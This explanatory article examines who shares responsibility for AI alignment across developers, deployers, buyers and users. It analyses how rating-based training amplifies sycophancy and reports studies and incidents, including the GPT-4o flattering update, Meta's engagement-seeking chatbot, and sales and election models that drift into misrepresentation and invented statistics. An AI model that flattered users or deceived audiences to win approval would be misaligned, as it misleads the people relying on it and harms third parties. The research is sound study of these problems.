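# Users, Buyers and Evaluators of AI Systems: Who Chooses What Is Deployed, and Who Is Responsible for Its Alignment

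## The people who decide which AI systems are used, and what responsibility means

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what it should, by the standards of the people who use it, the organisations that operate it and the people it affects. Most technical work on alignment concerns training, in which a model learns its behaviour from data and feedback. But a trained model affects very few people until someone releases it, builds a product on it, pays for the product, sets it up and keeps using it. Many of the people who make these decisions, including customers, procurement officers, office managers, auditors and ordinary users, have never worked on alignment. Researchers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much these people influence what AI systems do and whether they share responsibility for it.

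Definitions of alignment often leave open whose standards count. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes alignment as a propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the useful question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". An abstract published by the University of Oxford for a talk by Gabriel, a philosopher of AI, makes the case for counting people who are only affected by a system. It argues that definitions based on human intentions, or on being helpful, honest and harmless, neglect the need to justify a system to the people its actions affect.

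An alignment outcome is how a system behaves in use and the consequences of that behavior. A model can score well in its developer's tests and still have a poor alignment outcome in a particular office.

### One system, from training to a claimant

A hypothetical city benefits office buys an AI assistant to help its staff apply the rules on food assistance. Similar arrangements exist. In May 2026, Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, announced a tool of this kind for caseworkers in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main food-assistance programme in the United States. The tool runs on Claude, a model trained by the AI company Anthropic.

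A developer is an organisation that trains a model or builds a system on one. In the invented case, the company that trains the model decides what data to use, which answers to reward, and when and on what terms to release the result. It knows the model's test results and many of its failure modes. However, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer does not know how people will use the model, and its staff have probably never read this city's benefit rules. It still has the widest power in the chain to change things, because a change to the model can reach every product that runs on it. If the developer hosts the model, it also keeps that power after the sale. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) stresses that developers keep control over an assistant's behaviour, memory and thresholds for intervention, while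 users cannot independently verify that it operates in their interests. An update in March could make the assistant more cautious about irregular income even if no one at the benefits office asked for it.

A smaller company turns the model into a product. It chooses which model to build on, writes the standing instructions that accompany every question, connects the rulebooks and designs the screen. It also decides whether the assistant asks about the household before answering and whether it shows the page a rule came from. The company knows its own product well but sees the model mostly from outside. Reed and colleagues note that firms in its position often have less technical capacity than the developer, even though they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs. The company can rewrite its instructions in an afternoon and, with more effort, switch to another developer's model.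 It can also fine-tune the present model, which means training it further on narrower data, but it cannot change the original training.

The benefits office is both the purchaser, which selects and pays for the system, and the deployer, which puts it to use under its own authority. Through procurement, the process of specifying, selecting, contracting for and monitoring what it buys, the office decides whether to have an assistant, which one, and for what tasks. It knows its caseload and the mistakes it made last year. Its knowledge of the model comes from sales material, published test results and any trial it ran. It can write requirements into the contract, confine the assistant to looking up rules, train its staff, or switch the assistant off. The office is made up of several people, and the official who scores the bids may never meet the caseworkers who have to use the chosen system.

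A user is the person who interacts with the system, in this case the caseworker. According to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026), the Code for America tool gives a caseworker a plain-language answer with cited sources and suggested next steps, but the caseworker still decides eligibility. She knows the file and what the claimant told her, which the assistant may not. She can rephrase the question, open the source, or overrule the answer. She may also rely on the answer without enough scrutiny, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls automation bias. She may also stop using a tool after it has been bought. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that in a trial and pilot of a similar chatbot in Los Angeles, caseworkers' accuracy rose by an average of 40%, but their use of the tool tended to decline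 over time.

The last person is the claimant. She is an affected person, meaning someone whose interests the system touches, whether or not she uses it or chose it. She made none of the decisions above. She knows her own circumstances better than anyone else in the chain, but she may not know that an AI system was involved. She can complain or appeal, usually after the harm has happened.

Her interests can also differ from the office's. Route Fifty reports that a federal law of July 2025 shifts administrative costs to states according to their rates of SNAP payment error. An office under that pressure might welcome an assistant that queries every doubtful case, but a claimant waiting for food money might not. LaCroix argues more generally that a system can perform openly and almost perfectly and still be misaligned because it serves one group's goals at another's expense.

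Evaluators work alongside this chain, testing systems and reporting results that others rely on. An evaluator may be the developer's own testing team, an outside laboratory, a government institute, or two members of the office's staff who run a pilot. Evaluators decide what to measure and what to publish. They seldom change the system themselves, but their results can affect what developers release and what purchasers buy.

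Nobody in the chain sees all of it, and Reed and colleagues give three reasons. Firms keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality; a firm may not realise that it has created a risk; and some risks arise only when separately made parts are combined. In the benefits office, a model that tends to give one clear answer and a document store that holds two versions of the same rule may each be harmless alone, but together they produce a clear answer from the wrong version.

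### Overlapping roles and the meaning of "non-researcher"

Developer, deployer, purchaser and evaluator are roles, and one organisation can hold several of them. The benefits office already buys and deploys the model. If it fine-tunes the model on its own past decisions, it also becomes a developer. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, makes this point about deployers in general. Something similar has happened in New York City. Josephine Stratman of the New York Daily News reported that the city uses AI, developed with the consulting firm McKinsey, to catch mismatched calculations in SNAP cases before staff process them, and that it plans to bring the work in-house when the contract ends. The purchaser and deployer can also be different organisations, as when a state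 buys a system for its counties to run. So it helps to ask which role an organisation was playing when it made a particular decision.

Terms vary between sources, and "deployer" causes the most confusion. Reed and colleagues apply it to the firm that adapts a model for a particular use, which in the example is the product company. The EU AI Act applies it to the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, which in the example is the benefits office. The Act calls the developer a "provider".

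A non-researcher here is anyone who influences an AI system's selection or use without working on the technical problem of alignment. The definition depends on the person's work, not their employer, so a sales manager at the model developer counts and an alignment researcher employed by the city does not. NTIA's list of actors who may be neither developers nor deployers includes users, vendors, buyers, evaluators, testers, managers and fiduciaries. Some evaluators are alignment researchers and so fall outside the definition, while others, such as accountants, fall within it. The claimant is harder to classify. She has no influence while she merely receives a decision, and she becomes a non-researcher in this sense only if her complaint or appeal leads somebody to change how the office uses the assistant.

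### Causes, liabilities, blame and duties

Suppose the income rule changes in October and the product company loads the new rulebook three weeks late. The assistant quotes the old limit, the caseworker accepts it, and a claimant loses a month of food assistance. Asking who is responsible then raises several different questions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adapts his classification to AI systems.

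Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. The late update and the caseworker's acceptance of the answer both contributed. The office's decision to buy the assistant also contributed, but only in the sense that the error would not have happened this way without it. Causal responsibility alone does not imply criticism, since even the software has it.

Legal responsibility means owing a duty or compensation under the law. A court or tribunal might require the office to make up the lost payments even if all its staff behaved sensibly. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, cites strict liability (liability without fault) and vicarious liability (liability for someone else's actions, such as an employee's) as cases where legal and moral responsibility differ. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats a causal contribution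 as necessary for legal liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024), on safety-critical systems, accepts that a party can be vicariously responsible without one.

Moral responsibility means being open to blame for an outcome, or obliged to act because of it. Blame commonly depends on what a person knew and could control, though theories differ on the details. A caseworker who saw that the cited page was a year old and signed off anyway is open to blame. A colleague whose screen showed no date is much less open to blame, although her claimant lost the same amount of money.

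*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) distinguishes backward-looking responsibility, which is blame for what has already happened, from forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to act on what happens next. A manager who joins the benefits office in December had no part in the October error, so nobody can reasonably blame her for it. Once she learns of it, though, she ought to find the other households that lost money and make sure that the product company has corrected the rulebook. *What's my role?* records the usual view that moral responsibility requires a causal contribution. That seems right for blame, but the manager's duty does not depend on her having caused anything. The distinction matters in arguments about AI because "users share responsibility" can sound like an accusation when the speaker means only that users who notice a fault should report it.

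### Two positions on who is responsible for alignment

One view, called here the developer-responsibility view, is that alignment is settled in training and is therefore the developer's responsibility. The developer chooses what the model learns, knows its faults best, and can correct them for every customer at once. A benefits office cannot retrain the model or inspect how it works, and a claimant can do even less. Expert opinion partly supports this view. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who is responsible for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk. On a five-point scale, the developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all of them, while users and affected people received at most a "moderate" rating. One participant warned that assigning responsibility to affected people "risks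 reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

The survey only partly supports the view. Its participants rated governments, regulators and standards bodies, which don't train models, about as highly as developers. Saeri and colleagues also defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so we can't tell from a high rating which of these a participant had in mind. And the ratings record judgements about who should deal with risks, not how far training determines what a system does in an office.

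The shared-responsibility view holds that alignment depends partly on how a system is selected and used, so more than one party is responsible for it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses the first of these claims as a formula, B = f(M, S, C), where behaviour in use (B) depends on the model (M), the instructions and software around it (S), and the context (C), which covers who uses it, for what task and under what oversight. NTIA reports that commenters on its policy work argued similarly that some risks appear only after deployment, and that deployers can reduce or worsen the faults they inherit. Reed and colleagues argue that placing the whole burden on one party is unfair because it makes that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

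People who favour sharing responsibility disagree about how to divide it, and the shares need not be equal. Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the regulated organisation that uses the AI but extend some to its suppliers. The Center for Data Innovation told NTIA that regulators should focus on operators rather than developers. Lange assigns duties to whoever exercises the relevant control, so parties that share control share the duties. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) would give users a part in shaping a system's behaviour but denies that this absolves designers, developers or deployers. However, Saeri and colleagues observe that even well-understood risks can persist when responsibility is diffuse, and a claimant with five parties to complain to may get an answer from none of them.

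Analogies can be used to argue for or against holding an AI developer responsible for how its system behaves. Norhashim's *AI Governance Roundtable #1* summarises a meeting of officials, companies and academics at which participants compared the developer to a maker of components, whose design choices shape the finished product and who may be the only one to know its flaws. They also compared it to a supplier of raw materials, and to a university, which is not responsible for what its graduates do. Which comparison fits depends on how much of the final behaviour the developer designed and who could have known about the defects.

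Each position combines a factual claim with a moral one, and someone can accept the first without the second. They could agree that the benefits office's settings change the assistant's behaviour and still hold the developer responsible for selling a model that ordinary offices were bound to set up badly. Even if training completely determined each model's behaviour, the office could still be responsible for choosing which model its claimants had to deal with. The shared-responsibility view therefore needs evidence that choices made after training change outcomes more than trivially. It also requires that the people making those choices had real alternatives and enough information to tell them apart. Otherwise, they have causal responsibility but little moral responsibility.

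## How users' ratings and preferences change model behaviour

Developers use people's reactions to AI models as training material. When a user taps a thumbs-up under an answer, or picks the better of two answers, the developer can store the choice and later train the model to give more answers like it. Users' tastes can therefore affect training, a stage that the developer-responsibility view treats as the developer's own. The most closely studied risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Because many people like to hear that they are right, a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with them.

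### From a rating to a trained model

A chat model first learns from a large body of text and then from examples of good answers. Ratings come in at a later stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person sees one prompt with two replies, as visitors to public voting leaderboards do, and marks the reply they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score, with higher scores for the kinds of reply that people preferred. The chat model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model stands in for the raters, who could not read everything that the chat model writes during training.

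The raters are often paid annotators who follow the developer's guidelines, so the "human feedback" need not come from users. Users more often give a single reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings don't compare replies, so the developer trains the reward model to predict the probability that a reply will get a thumbs-up, and uses that probability as the score.

For paired comparisons, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that links scores to choices:

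P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two replies, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. When the scores are equal, raters prefer each reply half the time. The score gap, r(a) − r(b), is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer a to b.

Developers do not simply push the score as high as it will go, because a model under that pressure can drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before this stage. Training then aims to maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. A small β makes drifting cheap. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start their analysis from the known solution to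 this problem, although they write β for the inverse of the β used here:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The new probability of a reply y, π(y), is proportional to its old probability, π_ref(y), times a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score.

### How a 60% preference can become 98% flattery

Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office tells the assistant, incorrectly, that a household is over the income limit. One reply agrees and compliments her on a careful reading. The other points out that she has counted a payment that the rules exclude. If raters prefer the flattering reply in 60% of such pairs, the odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the reward gap is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

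If the model starts by giving each reply half the time and β is 0.1, dividing the gap by β gives about 4.05, and e^4.05 is roughly 57.7. After training, the model gives about 58 flattering replies for every candid one, so it flatters about 98% of the time.

Together, the two formulas imply that the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by the raters' odds to the power of 1/β. With β at 1, a model that started at 50:50 would flatter 60% of the time, as often as raters preferred it. With β at 0.1, the raters' odds go to the tenth power, so a mild majority preference for flattery would make the model flatter almost all the time. The rule also amplifies good judgement. If raters preferred candour by the same margin, with β still at 0.1, the model would flatter less than 2% of the time.

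| Raters who prefer the flattering reply | Flattering replies before training | β | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 55% | 50% | 0.1 | 88% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 2% |
| 60% | 1% | 0.1 | 37% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.6% |

The example is much simpler than real training. It allows only two replies, whereas a real model can write countless replies that differ in length, tone and accuracy as well as flattery. It assumes that raters lean the same way on every prompt, that the reward model captures their preference exactly, and that training reaches the mathematical optimum, which real methods only approximate. Developers also combine several rewards, some of which may favour candour. The 98% figure therefore illustrates how amplification works and is not an estimate for any product. The last row of the table matches Shapira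 and colleagues' point that training has very little to amplify when a model is confident in what it knows and almost never echoes the user's mistake to begin with.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier work on existing preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. The paper adds that a rater's own state while rating can also bias the data. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found reward gaps in favour of agreement on a nontrivial share of benchmark prompts, and these gaps predicted which way a model's behaviour drifted. According to their analysis, optimisation can enlarge a bias in the reward but cannot create one. Where a reward is learned from people's preferences, they trace the bias back to the feedback.

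### Training on users' reactions in a live product

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest public account of training on ordinary users' reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji to a reply, and the researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get one. They then trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three versions gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, both scored by reward models built on expert annotators' judgements.

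Meta then ran an A/B test, assigning users at random to different versions of the model and comparing the results. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with the moderate weight than to the baseline, and 28% more to the version with the highest weight. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Under heavier training, the model also learned to attract hearts by ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

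This is good evidence that users' taps can change how a model behaves, because the assignment was random and the test ran in the real product. It is much weaker evidence that users were better off, since hearts were what the developers had trained for. Han and colleagues did find that people who gave hearts more often on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week, but that is a correlation, and people also return to products that do them little good. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in the detailed results, and helpfulness fell more at the higher weight, although Han and colleagues write in the introduction that hearts rose "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The heart predictor also gave lower scores to some correct refusals, because people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing them. Trying to filter such cases out of the data made little difference.

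Users attached hearts to roughly 0.1% of the model's messages, and these clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which users bonded with the chatbot. The hearts therefore reflected almost nothing about other satisfied users, such as someone who asked a tax question and got a good answer.

### What sycophantic advice does to people, and how they rate it

In a two-part study published in Science, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that users liked flattery once they had experienced it. Users' ratings therefore can't be relied on to correct the problem.

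The first part measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The prompts included general requests for advice, statements about harmful or dishonest actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal dispute. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Cheng and colleagues chose only forum posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), testing ran from March to August 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The figures therefore describe a generation of systems that developers have since replaced.

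The second part consisted of three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives in an eight-turn live chat with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

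After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people felt 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those given critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given flattering advice. Telling people that the advice came from an AI system rather than a person made no detectable difference to these judgements.

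Participants also preferred the flattering advice. They rated its quality 9% to 15% higher, trusted its source more, and in the live chat were 13% more inclined to use the model again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy both causes the harm and drives engagement. This matters for training on ratings because people can give the higher score to advice that leaves them with worse judgement. They may do so in good faith, since some participants described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "honest".

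The size of the effect is harder to interpret than its direction. The experiments compared flattery with outright disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from the critical model making people feel less justified, rather than from the sycophantic one making them feel more justified. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so a person who felt more justified afterwards was not necessarily mistaken. The main outcomes were intentions that people stated after a single session, not their later behaviour. The quality ratings came from separate groups that each saw only one kind of advice, so they can't be used to derive the 60% in the worked example, which would require people to choose between two replies side by side.

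The ratings also leave out the person on the other side of the quarrel. A friend who never gets an apology is harmed by the flattering advice but cannot rate it. Economists call harm to people who had no part in the choice an externality. The claimant in the benefits office is in the same position as the friend, because only the caseworker rates the assistant.

### Whether warning users helps

One response is to warn users that a chatbot may flatter them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, note that legislative proposals now include such labels. They tested labels in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 participants, who each discussed a real conflict from their own life with the same sycophantic version of GPT-4o. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner throughout the chat that read "This chatbot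 is AI, not human." A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw that warning plus a sentence about the behaviour's negative effects on relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings slightly lowered participants' trust in the chatbot, their belief that it was objective and their wish to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did not make participants feel any less understood or validated, and no label reliably changed how strongly they believed they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

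These results do not rule out an effect of warnings on judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that mattered, and their estimates for the two explicit warnings are compatible with a slightly larger reduction in how right people felt. No group used a candid chatbot, so the experiment can compare labels but cannot show how much of the sycophantic model's influence remained. Still, any protective effect in this setting was probably small, and simply disclosing that a chatbot is an AI system seems to offer almost no protection.

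The longest warning in the experiment lowered participants' ratings of the chatbot's replies by 0.14 standard deviations. Training on warned users' ratings might therefore reward flattery a little less, which would narrow the reward gap without closing it, though the researchers did not test this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' feedback influenced both how OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and its decision to release the update. The company began rolling it out on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

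The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to the chatbot's memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable replies, probably amplified the shift. In the terms of the worked example, the developer put more weight on a score with a gap in favour of flattery and less on the score that offset it.

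Users' reactions then helped the update pass review. Before releasing a new version, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Results from the company's standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests that governed release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions and launched the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

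By Sunday, after two days of monitoring early use and user feedback, the company saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, test for sycophancy before release, and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when users' ratings were good.

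User feedback both contributed to the fault and helped to expose it. A thumbs rating records a reaction to one reply, often within seconds, while a complaint can describe a pattern over a weekend of use. The people who complained may also not have been the ones who gave ratings. The episode is limited evidence about causes because OpenAI is the only source for what happened inside the company and described its explanation as an early assessment. Neither of its accounts describes a test that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes, so how much the signal contributed is unknown.

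### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users can also try to influence which models stay available. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users objected. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, found that some had built their work around the way GPT-4o behaved and lost access to it without notice. Others thought GPT-5 less creative or less pleasant, and many objected on principle to losing the choice. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* cites research by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University on nearly 1,500 posts from that period. Over a fifth of the users in that research called the chatbot a companion.

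OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model again, saying that feedback from the users who had wanted it back had "directly shaped" the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and let users choose a tone (OpenAI, 2026). With those changes made and only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day, the company withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users revolted again, partly over the newer model's colder personality. A petition to keep GPT-4o attracted more than 20,000 signatures, and some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions.

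The second revolt did not reverse the decision, but the campaign has continued. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the campaign's posts by theme and placed nearly 10% of them under users' rights and the governance of AI, which suggests that some participants wanted a say in such decisions generally. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that in October 2026 campaigners were asking OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others could run it. The article also reports that OpenAI planned to stop offering developers the earliest version of the model on 23 October.

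The campaign won about six months of extra access and, on OpenAI's account, some influence over the personality of later models. A wish for flattery may explain only part of the campaign, since OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, and a person can want warmth or a familiar tool without wanting false agreement. The campaigners were also a self-selected group, so their wishes may differ from those of most users. The 0.1% figure is not a reliable measure of how unusual they were, because it may include people without a subscription, who could not have chosen GPT-4o.

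### Developers decide how much ratings count

People who hold the developer-responsibility view reply that ratings change a model only through the developer's decisions. At Meta, Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs as the signal, set the three weights, and judged the moderate one to be the healthiest balance. Users who tapped a heart had no part in these decisions. Shapira and colleagues show that a developer can also correct the reward, and derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was.

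These choices can change the model's behaviour substantially even if nothing about the users changes. Suppose the developer in the worked example adds a second signal, for accuracy, which scores the candid reply 0.5 higher than the flattering one. The raters still prefer flattery 60% of the time, but the combined gap now favours candour by about 0.095. With β at 0.1, the trained model flatters about 28% of the time instead of 98%.

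The reply is strong as a claim about control, and OpenAI accepted it in its own case, writing that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". But users' preferences still have an effect. If raters didn't like flattery, the signal would contain no bias for a developer to amplify or correct. Their preferences also affect how a developer wants to use its control. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb a behaviour that brings people back. Developers can't sensibly discard the feedback, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and their own tests may have missed it.

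Users therefore have some causal responsibility for sycophancy, but each person's share is tiny, and users can't see how much weight their ratings will carry. Whether they can be blamed without knowing this is a separate moral question. OpenAI knew in April 2025 that it had added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and that its testers had doubts, and only OpenAI could have lowered the signal's weight or delayed the launch.

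## Whether customers' choices reward safer systems

A thumbs-up changes a model only if the developer decides to train on it, but a customer who dislikes how a system behaves can spend their money elsewhere. If enough customers leave risky products for safer ones, developers gain a commercial reason to build safer products, even if regulators don't require it. Economists call this market discipline, and the shared-responsibility view depends partly on how well it works.

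### When buying favours the safer product

Customers' choices reward safer systems when customers can tell how safe each system is, value that safety, have an acceptable alternative, and bear the harm themselves if something goes wrong. If any of these conditions fails, the reward shrinks or disappears.

Safety is often hard for buyers to observe. A benefits office can see in a demonstration how fast an assistant answers, but not how often it will misread irregular income over the next year. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem for privacy in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*. Consumers who can't identify the suppliers that protect their data can't reward them, so prices give suppliers no reason to offer protection.

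Buyers may also notice a fault and like it, as the experiments on flattering advice found. Those who dislike a fault still need an alternative, and saved conversations, connected documents and trained staff make switching hard even when a rival sells something better.

The last condition fails when the harm is an externality, as when a claimant wrongly loses food assistance. The office may later pay for appeals and corrections, but it loses less than the claimant does. Buyers can make up for this if they care about other people's losses as if they were their own.

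A logit model shows how these conditions affect sales. It has the same logistic form as the Bradley–Terry formula for raters:

P(a buyer chooses the safer product) = σ(V_safer − V_rival)

V is the value buyers place on a product, and σ is the logistic function. The model gives probabilities because buyers differ in ways V leaves out, such as brand loyalty or a colleague's advice.

Suppose two assistants cost the same. The safer one checks the date of every rule and asks more questions, and buyers value it 0.3 units less for the inconvenience. If they count only the trouble that errors cause them and value the extra safety at 0.1, the safer assistant is worth 0.2 less to them than the other and gets about 45% of sales. If they also counted the harm to claimants and valued the extra safety at 0.5, it would be worth 0.2 more and get about 55%.

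| What buyers know and count | Value placed on safety | Gap in value | Safer product's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cannot see any difference in safety | 0 | −0.3 | 43% |
| They count only harm to themselves | 0.1 | −0.2 | 45% |
| They value safety as much as the lost convenience | 0.3 | 0 | 50% |
| They also count harm to others | 0.5 | +0.2 | 55% |
| They count harm to others, but only half can see the difference | 0.5 for half, 0 for half | +0.2 or −0.3 | 49% |

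These invented numbers illustrate how incentives can reverse. In the second row, the maker of the safer product could raise its share from 45% to 50% by dropping the extra checks and matching its rival. In the fourth row, the same decision would lower its share by five points. The last row shows that concern for others isn't enough. Every buyer in it cares about claimants, but the safer product still sells slightly worse because half the buyers can't tell which product is safer.

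### Training a model to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when a business trains a model to win over an audience that can't check the model's claims. They used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to a source text, such as the product description.

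For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions of a message. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members with different personalities, each of whom picked the product to buy, the candidate to support or the post to like. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments on both versions.

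Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. GPT-4o read the messages and flagged several kinds of harmful content. In sales messages, it looked for misrepresentation, meaning claims that would probably count as unfair or deceptive. Its test for "disinformation" flagged only numbers or statistics that were not in the source text, so it would flag a correct figure that the source omitted and miss a false statement without numbers.

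| Task | Model and training method | Win rate against untrained model | Content flagged | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, preferred versions only | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, with comments | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen, preferred versions only | 50.1% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% |
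| Elections | Llama, with comments | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen, preferred versions only | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, with comments | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, with comments | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is by combining results from different models and training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the Llama model that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in deceptive marketing, while the one with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points with Qwen's rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric. Llama's own rises were 26.2% and 8.5%, so the abstract understates the first harm and overstates the second.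 Only the social media figures, a gain of 7.5 points with 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single model and method. The "increase in sales" is also a gain in win rate, meaning that simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time instead of half the time.

A large percentage rise can also come from a low starting rate. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is an increase from roughly 23 to 27 pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, and in two of those runs it flagged the same share, 2.54%, before and after training, so the whole average increase comes from the remaining run. Qwen's increase in social media disinformation is much better supported. It went from about 17 posts before training to 49 after, with similar results in every run. One of its posts raised the death toll of a bombing in Quetta from the "at least 78" in the source article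 to 80.

Llama's social media disinformation fell under both training methods, by 14.7% and 28.9%. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, sex, education and income, social media disinformation fell in three of the four combinations of model and method and rose by 77% in the other. Average election disinformation did not change. Populist language and misrepresentation in sales rose on average with both audiences, so El and Zou treat these two results as more robust.

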